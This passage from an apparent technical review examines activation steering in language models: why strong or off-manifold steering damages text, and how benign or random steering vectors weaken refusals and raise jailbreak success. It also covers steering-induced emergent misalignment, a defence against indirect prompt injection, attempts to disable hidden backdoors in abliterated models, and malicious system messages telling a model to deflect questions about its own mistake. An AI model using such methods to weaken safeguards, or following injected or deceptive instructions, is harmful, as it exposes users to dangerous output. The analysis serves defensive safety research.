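The theorem is also about internal states, and different states can lead to similar behaviour. For example, Mishra and colleagues found that forcing Llama 3 8B to begin its reply with "Here" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% they got by steering.

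### The validity decay model

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a formula that links distance to damage. The model describes two quantities, preference and utility. Both are defined using a pair of matching answers to each question, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility is the log-odds of giving either answer instead of anything else.

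The formula multiplies the effect of steering by a validity factor D, which is highest near the manifold and falls towards zero away from it. For positive strengths,

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (sα + b)·D(α) + b₀

utility = u·D(α) + u₀

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is supposed to meet the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before validity falls, and p sets how fast validity then declines. The slope s is how much preference would rise with each unit of strength if validity stayed at 1. The other letters are constants.

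Suppose that α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and s = 1, and ignore the constants:

| Strength α | Validity D | Gain in preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Preference rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks and then declines, while utility only declines. The model gets there through a mixture of assumptions and fitting:

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
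|---|---|
| Natural activations lie near a manifold | Assumed |
| Later layers work less well further from it | Assumed |
| Stronger steering moves activations further from it | Assumed |
| The shape of D | Chosen because it is smooth, positive and falls off gradually |
| α₀, L and p, with separate values for negative strengths | Fitted to the curves |
| The slope and the constants | Fitted to the curves |

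Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three datasets. For difference-of-means vectors, R² was between 0.95 and 0.99. The curves had similar shapes when the researchers scaled up the changes made by fine-tuning or LoRA.

A good fit is weak evidence for the manifold, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the data form a smooth curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows that overload and normalisation also produce such curves. Utility is a narrow measure of quality, because a fluent answer that differs from both prepared answers counts as a loss.

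Fitting a single D to both curves would be a stricter test of the model. Validity is supposed to be a property of the activation, so a D fitted to the utility curve should also predict where the preference curve bends. Measuring the distance from natural activations directly, instead of inferring it from the fit, would be better still.

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, a way of training vectors to favour the target answer while keeping both answers likely. On AXBENCH concepts, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 overall in both models, compared with 1.06 and 1.00 for the difference of means. An earlier training method had already scored 1.56 and 1.64. SPLIT doesn't measure distance from a manifold, so its success doesn't show that the manifold explanation is right.

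### Steering along a curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) measures the curved region instead of assuming it. The study uses concepts with a known order (weekdays, months, letters and ages) and tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday.

The researchers recorded activations at layer 28 and kept the 64 dimensions along which the activations varied most. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. For weekdays, this gives seven points, which lie around a loop in calendar order. They joined the points with a smooth curve called a spline, and fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the unsteered model gave to each answer.

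To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with points along either the fitted curve or the straight line between the two days' averages. Along the curve, a path from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model's answers changed in that order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint of that line, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer in some tasks.

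Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities were from the curve of natural outputs and summed this distance along each path. They also ran the test in reverse by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow that curve. The last two columns of the table show how closely these activations and the straight line each matched the activation curve.

| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Match (R²), activations found by search | Match (R²), straight line |
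|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on the straight line as on the curve. The reverse test also supports this, because a search guided only by outputs found activations that roughly followed the curve. The researchers saw the same contrast in a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous position.

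These results show that a straight path can produce unnatural outputs even between two natural activations, so the trouble isn't limited to extreme strength. They don't show that later layers behave unpredictably off the curve. If the remaining layers were exactly linear, the output halfway along the line would be the geometric mean of the two endpoint distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. With invented numbers:

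| Answer | At Monday | Halfway | At Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | 36% | 1% |
| Tuesday | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| Wednesday | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Thursday | 1% | 36% | 90% |
| Other words | 3% | 11% | 3% |

In this example, probability jumps from Monday to Thursday and other words become more likely, even though every layer treats the activation in the same simple way. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the real system may be close to this case. Comparing the measured midpoint with the geometric mean would show how much is left for unpredictable behaviour to explain.

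Manifold steering is also harder to apply to ordinary goals. Weekdays have a known order and one-word answers, but nobody knows which curve leads from a neutral tax letter to a joyful one. The experiment replaced the whole activation within the 64 dimensions used for the fit, whereas ordinary steering has to preserve the rest of the prompt's content.

### One vector for four tasks

The difference of means relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions. People often also assume that a longer vector represents more of the same feature, and that the sum of two vectors represents both features at once. Hewitt (2026) reported in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that both of these additional assumptions can fail in a language model.

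In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector at four strengths, so that each strength steers towards a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks is to write responses with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A linear channel with added noise can't do this if the receiver reads each behaviour separately. Steering then changes each reading by α times a fixed amount. Suppose one unit of the vector raises a "gloomy" reading by 1 and a "brief" reading by 0.5, and a behaviour appears when its reading reaches 4. The answers become gloomy at α = 4 and also brief at α = 8, and they stay gloomy at every higher strength. Noise can blur these thresholds, but it can't make gloom disappear reliably at one strength and return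 at another. Adding two vectors likewise changes each reading by the sum of their separate effects.

Competition between behaviours weakens this argument. If only the behaviour with the highest score appears, a linear system can switch to an unrelated one:

| Vector | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Second | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first vector produces task 1, the second produces task 2, and their sum produces task 3. Competition can also make a behaviour appear only at intermediate strengths, as "pleased" did in the four-word example. This explanation applies only to behaviours that exclude each other, and an answer can be both gloomy and brief. A plot of log-odds against strength could help test it. If the later layers are linear and there is no normalisation, the log-odds between any two next words change linearly with α, even when the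 more likely word changes.

Hewitt concludes that the network processes these directions in a highly non-linear way. This counts against a channel with a linear receiver but is compatible with one that has thresholds or other non-linear steps. It doesn't show that unnatural activations are responsible, since natural activations go through the same non-linear layers.

### Do optimised vectors tell us about ordinary ones?

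One could object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because an optimiser searching thousands of dimensions can find a vector that meets unusual demands. Optimisation has also found vectors that make a model recite random tokens. Finding such vectors shows that they exist, but not that a difference of means is likely to behave like one.

Hewitt rejects the idea that ordinary vectors are more natural than trained ones. An average of activations is itself an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and trained vectors usually steer better with fewer side effects. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

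Some evidence supports Hewitt's doubts about ordinary vectors. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used four steering methods to make vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, then decomposed the vectors into sparse autoencoder features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Flaws in the autoencoder may partly explain this, but the result gives no reason to treat these vectors as the model's own features.

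The experiments don't show how often ordinary steering switches behaviour in this way. In the sweeps described earlier, the target behaviour usually became more common, then levelled off or declined as the text broke down. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. Even so, a vector tested at one strength, or on its own, may do something different at another strength or when combined with other vectors.

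### Removing the sharp directions

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026), Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues examined which parts of an ordinary steering vector the later layers react to most. For each behaviour, they chose a target first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as −log of its probability. They then calculated the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. It shows in which directions the loss curves sharply when the vector changes slightly. They call these directions sharp and the least sensitive ones flat.

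Their correction subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions e₁ to e₁₅:

v_clean = v − Σ ⟨v, eᵢ⟩eᵢ

This removes only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector has a cosine above 0.974 with the original. The researchers tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It improved on the difference of means in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 in one Mistral layer. Some of the gains on sycophancy were only about a percentage point.

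The largest gains came when the researchers tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. The ranges in the table cover several layers.

| Model and scoring | No steering | Difference of means | Sharp directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, keywords | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keywords | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral 7B, one layer, AI judge | 52% | 68% | 88% |

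In Qwen and Llama, the original vector weakened the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Reversing its sign helped less than removing the sharp part, so a wrong sign doesn't fully explain the failure. But the figures depend heavily on the set-up. With the reversed vector applied at the same layer in two tests, Qwen refused 68% of harmful requests in one and 24% in the other, which used a lower strength and a different scoring method.

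Azizi and colleagues also steered with only the sharp part of the vector, scaled up to the full vector's length. The unwanted first word was then more likely than the target on 53% to 100% of inputs. They call this a reversal, but the measure doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference between the two words. Steering with parts of the vector along random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most cases, so only the higher rates suggest that sharp directions are especially harmful. The target words are also crude, since the one for refusal was "I", which begins both "I can't help" and "I'd be happy to help".

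The improvement in generated text is stronger evidence, and it fits a channel that amplifies some directions much more than others. Suppose the later layers amplify a sharp direction ten times as much as a typical one, and a steering vector of length 1 has 2% of its squared length along that sharp direction. That part has a length of 0.14, so it contributes 1.4 to the output, while the rest of the vector contributes 0.99. Even a linear network can have sharp directions, because the main term of the Hessian measures how strongly the later layers amplify a push.

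The study therefore doesn't favour the manifold account, but it does suggest that distance alone is a poor measure of harm, because two pushes of equal length can have very different effects. In the case the researchers examined, ordinary variation didn't identify the sharp directions either, since they overlapped with the 15 directions in which activations vary most no more than random directions would.

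### Predictions that would separate the accounts

As in a test for overlap, the relative strength of the steering and the angle by which it turns the activation have to stay fixed. The test also has to use strengths at which text quality falls, because plateaus can hide the effect of weaker steering.

| Change, at the same relative strength and angle | If interference and overload cause the damage | If unnatural activations cause the damage |
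|---|---|---|
| Use a random vector | No more damage than with the real vector | More damage |
| Build the vector from more examples | Less damage, if the vector was noisy | Little change |
| Choose a shift that stays closer to natural activations | Little change | Less damage |
| Train the later layers on steered activations | Lost content stays lost | Text quality recovers |

The prediction about random vectors follows from geometry. A difference of means connects two averages of natural activations, so it should lie partly along directions in which activations naturally vary. A random vector lies almost entirely outside those directions, so it should leave the region of natural activations faster if that region is thin. On the noisy-channel account, a random vector displaces as much of the original content as a difference of means does and causes as much chance crosstalk, but it doesn't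 systematically overlap with related features.

The results so far mostly go against the simplest version of the manifold account. Random vectors had almost no effect in tests by Ong and colleagues, though the tests stayed below the strength at which text degenerates. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, random turns did less damage than turns along directions of high natural variation. The account could still hold if the later layers ignore some unnatural changes, but it would then need a measure of distance that reflects what those layers are sensitive to.

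The best evidence for the manifold account comes from training models on steered activations. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report injected concepts stayed fluent under strong steering, perhaps because the training had made these states familiar. But the training also changed how the models answer questions in general. A cleaner experiment would be to freeze the layers up to the steered one, train the later layers only to continue ordinary text under steering, and then test the model with vectors for concepts not used in training. If the model became fluent again but still missed details of the prompt, unfamiliar states would explain the incoherence and overload would explain the lost details.

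## Why can harmless steering weaken a model's refusals?

A steering vector built for something harmless, such as writing in Portuguese, can make a model answer dangerous requests that it would normally refuse. Some vectors do this because they overlap with the direction that controls refusals, but random vectors applied at high strength sometimes do it too. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its answer, so a small shift in their probabilities can change the rest of the answer.

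### Random vectors and benign features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered several open models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests on topics such as fraud and malware. Without steering, the models refused every request. The researchers added a random vector to the activations of a middle layer at almost every token of the prompt and the answer. They tested 1,000 such vectors on each of three models, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

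Llama 3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases at a relative strength of c = 0.75, and Qwen 2.5 7B in 3.8% at c = 0.5. Adding sparse autoencoder features to Llama at a slightly later layer also produced a compliance rate of 4.6%. Of the 1,000 features tested, 817 made Llama comply with at least one request, and the worst made it comply with 35. The features that caused the most compliance represented harmless concepts such as brand identity and verbs that express possibility.

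The paper's summary gives a range of 1% to 13% for random vectors, depending on the model and the prompt. An earlier version gave 2% to 27%, which people still quote.

These steering strengths are high, since at c = 0.75 a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by 37°. In a separate test on a single request, Llama reached 18%, but only at c = 2.

If a model refuses every harmful request, its compliance rate is zero, so any disturbance that changes some of those decisions raises the rate. A rise from zero therefore doesn't show that steering pushes models towards harm in particular.

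### Weaker refusals or general damage?

Korznikov and colleagues ruled out the most obvious kinds of damage. At c = 0.75, Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish couldn't raise the rate of harmful answers, and a human check confirmed 94 of 100 answers marked harmful. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model could keep its score while becoming worse at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones.

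Testing harmless requests as well would help to separate the possibilities:

| Effect of steering | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes less willing to refuse | More | Fewer |
| The model becomes more willing to refuse | Fewer | More |
| The model distinguishes the two kinds of request less well | More | More |

A second control would start from requests the model already answers some of the time, so steering could lower the rate of answering as well as raise it. A third would compare refusal with another trained habit that is just as consistent before steering, such as admitting that a question has no known answer. If random vectors of the same relative strength broke both habits equally often, refusal would not be especially fragile.

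The third comparison matters because Ong and colleagues found that random directions barely changed the behaviours they measured. Either refusal is unusually fragile or *The Rogue Scalpel* used stronger random vectors, and only a test at matched strength could distinguish these explanations.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* includes the first two controls. It tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The models received harmful requests either alone or inside one of two standard jailbreak templates, which are fixed wordings meant to prevent a refusal.

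Without a template, steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50, so steering can also make a model safer. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak.

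In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector made jailbreaks more successful and reduced refusals of harmless requests, while the vector against LGBTQ rights had the opposite effects. These results match the first two rows of the table above, so the vectors mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse.

The study attributes the change to overlap with the refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected jailbreak success. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, it explained 2%. These results come from the template that showed the clearest effect and, judging by the reported p-values, from only about nine vectors per model.

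The researchers removed the overlap by subtracting the refusal direction from each vector, but this helped much less than those figures suggest. The average change in jailbreak success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models.

Both results can be true if several directions support refusal. A vector that opposes one of them may also tend to oppose the others. Its overlap with that one direction would then predict how much it weakens refusal overall, but removing the overlap would leave its effect through the other directions. The study suggests this explanation, and also that later layers may recreate the overlap after it is removed.

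Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain the results in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The 30 most harmful autoencoder features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with that direction. A feature that overcame one refusal also usually failed on other requests. If each vector simply made the model less likely to refuse, one that worked on a firmly refused request should also work on less firmly refused ones, but Korznikov and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. Strong steering in arbitrary directions seems instead to change how the model processes particular requests, which in channel terms is distortion at the receiver.

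### Why the first words matter

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors made from harmless data can weaken refusals even when they serve a practical purpose, such as making a model more compliant or having it answer in JSON. These vectors lowered the probability of words that open a refusal and moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones.

A vector that steers a model toward JSON can weaken refusals without any harmful content. JSON answers usually open with a bracket, so the vector makes a bracket more likely, which leaves less probability for "I'm sorry". Once an answer has begun in the required format, the model tends to continue it, as Llama 3 8B did when Mishra and colleagues forced its answer to begin with "Here".

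The same shift can be harmless for one request and decisive for another. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a refusal opening by 2 on every prompt. With invented starting probabilities:

| Request | Chance of a refusal opening before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Harmful but ambiguous | 95% | 72% |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 80% | 35% |

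If the model always picks the most likely opening, only the last answer changes. This would explain why steering affected plain requests modestly and requests inside templates strongly. Differences in the starting probability could also explain why Llama's compliance under random steering ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud and deception.

### Three kinds of specificity

A standard safety test can miss this shift, because plainly harmful requests have the most room to absorb it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose checking whether steering changes only what it should in three ways:

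| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test when reducing over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, MMLU and school maths problems |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Refusal of ordinary harmful requests |
| Robust | The same related behaviour on shifted prompts | Refusal of harmful requests with jailbreak wording added |

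Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce it in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using five steering methods, including the difference of means. All five reduced over-refusal and largely preserved general ability and refusals of ordinary harmful requests, but they made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

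The vulnerability remained when the researchers designed the steering to protect proper refusals. One of the five methods makes the over-refusal direction perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals. For the other four, the researchers also tested versions that explicitly protect refusals of harmful requests. A uniform shift in the log-odds would produce this pattern, since it would reverse the less firm refusals and leave the firm ones intact.

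Steering can also make behaviours other than refusal less robust. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models followed documents better and still answered well from memory when they had none, but they were more easily led astray by irrelevant or misleading text. So the loss of robustness can't come entirely from something specific to refusal training.

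Researchers had rarely tested steering for such failures. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that two examined steering's effect on closely related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour persisted when the prompts shifted.

### When a low count of harmful answers means gibberish

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could reproduce this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and used the average difference between their activations as the vector. This vector came from a model trained to do something harmful, unlike the benign vectors above.

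The original model gave no harmful answers to two sets of about 300 harmful requests each. Steered at α = 3, it gave coherent harmful answers to 23% of one set and 35% of the other, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned model. The researchers steered only the prompt and the first three tokens of each answer, which is further evidence that the opening words matter. The exact rates are uncertain because another experiment, listed with the same strength, layers and requests, gave 34% instead of 23%.

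The tests used direct harmful requests, so they measured the loss of refusals more than broad misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while giving harmful answers to open-ended questions.

They also varied the strength, this time steering layers 0 to 15:

| Strength α | Harmful and coherent answers, out of 313 | Share |
|---|---|---|
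| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The rates at α = 1 and α = 5 are almost the same, but the model hadn't become safe again at α = 5. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. At α = 5, only four answers were coherent, and many of the others were probably little more than repeated formatting marks.

The fall between α = 2.5 and α = 3 is misleading in the same way. At α = 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. The harmful share was 13% of all requests but 63% of coherent answers. *The Rogue Scalpel* counts incoherent answers as safe, which also lowers the harmful share, and it too reports that one model, Falcon 3 7B, complied less when steering became too strong. A safety test of steering therefore needs to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

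A vector made in the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers at α = 3, and almost all of its answers were coherent. This suggests that the content of the fine-tuning matters. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to equal length, so the secure-code vector may just have been shorter. Steering with a random vector as long as the insecure-code vector would show how much of the harm comes from length alone.

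### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that much of the loss of safety comes from a part of the steering vector that contributes little to the intended effect. In an earlier paper they both worked on, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, subtracting the known refusal direction had helped only slightly. Their new method, CAST (unrelated to COAST), learns a direction r and removes the part of the steering vector that lies along it, as Azizi and colleagues did with sharp directions.

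An optimiser searches for the r that best restores refusal words at the start of answers to harmful requests. The corrected vector must still act much like the original on prompts that bring out the target behaviour, and it must not add refusals on harmless prompts. The optimiser gives each of these constraints more weight when the current r breaks it and less when r satisfies it.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used to learn r. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded at α = 1.

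| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The worst result for Llama fell from 51.2% to 8.3%. At strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, CAST never raised any jailbreak's success rate more than 4.6 points above its unsteered level. On average, the corrected vectors kept 105% of the intended effect in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. False refusals on ordinary instructions rose in only one test, by half a point. On harmless requests worded to look dangerous, they stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered level.

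Reversing the original steering vectors (α = −1) made both Qwen models harder to jailbreak on average, as expected if the vectors overlap with a refusal direction. In Llama, reversing them raised jailbreak success by about 3 points and false refusals by about 2, although nearly all of the increase in false refusals came from one behaviour. Llama may therefore also have become slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

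On the Qwen models, CAST reduced jailbreak success below its unsteered level, whereas removing only the harmful part of a vector should return it to that level. CAST may therefore do more than remove the harmful part, because subtracting a direction can also add a push towards refusal. Suppose a vector has a component of 1 along the intended effect and −0.2 along refusal. Removing its component along the refusal axis leaves (1, 0). Removing its component along the slightly tilted direction (0.2, −0.98) leaves about (0.92, 0.19), which keeps most of the intended effect and now encourages refusal. CAST's objective rewards such a result because it favours refusals beyond the unsteered level when the constraints allow them.

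When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for the corrigibility vector in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the vector no longer produced the intended behaviour. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered jailbreak success by another 2 points but cut the intended effect by more than half. The loss of safety can therefore be separated from the intended effect only if the optimiser is constrained to preserve that effect during its search.

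## Can steering be relied on as a safety control?

Steering works well enough for auditing and as one defence among several, but developers can't yet rely on it alone. Its failures matter in different ways depending on whether a developer keeps steering on for every user, turns it on only when a detector finds a problem, or uses it before release to look for hidden faults.

| Job | Failures that matter most |
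|---|---|
| Constant push in deployment | The push damages ordinary answers, weakens refusals or has no effect on some inputs |
| Push applied when a detector fires | The detector misses a case or fires on ordinary text, or the push itself fails |
| Auditing before release | Steering fails to bring out a hidden fault, or causes misbehaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show |

Auditors can try many steering vectors and strengths, and they can tolerate damaged text because no user receives it. Steering that is always on as a safety control has to work for every user at one setting.

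### The margin between too weak and too damaging

Suppose the strength needed to steer an input averages 1.0 and the strength that damages the answer averages 1.6. Both vary between inputs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Now suppose that unfamiliar inputs need a strength of 1.4 on average but suffer damage at the same strengths as before. With these invented numbers:

| Strength | Familiar inputs steered | Unfamiliar inputs steered | Inputs damaged |
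|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1.3 | 84% | 37% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 1.7 | 99% | 84% | 63% |

A strength of 1.3 is a reasonable choice for familiar inputs, but it steers only 37% of unfamiliar ones. Steering 84% of those requires a strength of 1.7, which damages 63% of answers. If the strength needed to steer an input is independent of the strength that damages its answer, the best single strength steers 71% of familiar inputs without damage, but only 40% of unfamiliar ones.

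Choosing a strength separately for each input would help. Someone who always knew the strengths at which steering starts to work and starts to cause damage could steer 92% of familiar inputs and 68% of unfamiliar ones without damage. For the remaining inputs, any strength high enough to work also causes damage.

In Braun's results, steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions, which suggests that the vector's direction is more of a problem than its strength. Stronger steering can't fix those cases, although the example assumes that steering always works if it is strong enough.

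### A constant push against injected instructions

The strongest evidence for a constant push comes from a narrow defence against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email and waits for an AI agent to read and obey them. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, built a steering vector from pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed such an instruction. The defence subtracts the vector from every token of retrieved text while the model reads it, then restores the activation's original length:

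h ← ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the vector scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of activations along d in the retrieved text used to build the vector. The tests used values of α between 5 and 12 on five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters.

The defence never directly changes the activations for the user's request, the system message or the model's own answer. This limits the side effects, because the steering mainly affects how the model processes untrusted text. The defence also has no detector for an attacker to evade.

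| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| New injection attempts, range across models | 21–100% | 0–17% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, range across models | 10–49% | 0.6–7.9% |
| Attacker who adapts to the defence, two models | 67% and 73% | 17.5% and 18.8% |

The agents kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, although they lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. On the four more capable models, the other defences with lower attack rates on AgentDojo either reduced ordinary performance by 22–89% or required fine-tuning.

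Knowing the exact vector didn't help attackers much. When Russinovich gave it to an optimiser that could compute gradients through the defended model, the optimiser succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. A simpler search over different wordings succeeded in 3 of 18 samples. Some blandly worded instructions still worked because the fixed push was too weak to stop them. In the example above, the push is likewise too weak for some inputs at every strength.

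The defence was also only partly successful when the attacker changed a detail of the agent's action, such as the recipient of a legitimate message, but not the action itself. Probes could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail only while the model was writing that detail, and steering the model at that point didn't remove the decision. The defence doesn't cover cases where the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, since obeying them may then be correct.

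Russinovich rejected most candidate directions. To pass, a direction had to reduce attack success when subtracted and increase it when added, without stopping the model from acting. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the chosen direction raised the share of injected instructions the model followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. Matched random directions never raised attack success. Two other directions distinguished attacks from ordinary text but had no effect when used for steering, so a direction that detects attacks may not help prevent them.

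### Backdoors that nobody has seen in action

A constant push worked much worse against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about modified open models that people download. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. Someone could add a backdoor at the same time, and a change in the weights alone wouldn't reveal it, because abliteration changes them too.

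Harabor and colleagues built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in probes for detecting backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. They never found one push that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Steering worked better with a direction derived from the trigger, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

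Differences in what the defender knows may explain much of the gap between these results and those of CounterSteer. Russinovich could collect episodes in which an injected instruction succeeded and others in which it failed. Someone facing an unknown backdoor has only examples of ordinary behaviour, which may never show the difference needed to build a useful steering vector. Steering vectors are therefore better suited to correcting known failures than to protecting against unknown ones.

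Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, while a written answer depends on hundreds, each of which influences the next. Steering could leave the scores for A and B in the right order but still make the model ramble.

### Steering only when a detector fires

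Applying the push only when a detector flags an attack can greatly reduce the damage to ordinary answers. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the push has a strength of 1.3 and the detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. Compared with a constant push, the share of ordinary answers damaged falls from 16% to 0.16%, while the share of attacks steered falls slightly, from 84% to 80%. The detector is therefore worth using unless attackers learn to avoid it.

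*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant push with two gated methods, which steer a token only when its activation's position ρ along the honesty direction is below a threshold m. The threshold comes from a classifier trained to tell honest answers from dishonest ones by their activations. The target method sets ρ to a chosen value. The mirror method adds 2α(m − ρ) to ρ, which reflects the activation across the threshold when α = 1 and moves it further when α is larger.

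Suppose the threshold is 2, the constant push adds 4, the target value is 6 and the mirror method uses α = 1:

| Reading before steering | Constant push | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The constant push moves the last token even though that token already scores as honest. The mirror method makes only a small change to a token just below the threshold.

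Herbster and colleagues tested whether these methods could restore good behaviour under a malicious system message. In the honesty test, the message told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect the affected user's questions about the mistake. In the compassion test, the message made the model dismissive towards people in distress. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

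| System message and steering | Honesty | Text quality, honesty test | Compassion | Text quality, compassion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good message, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious message, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious, constant push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

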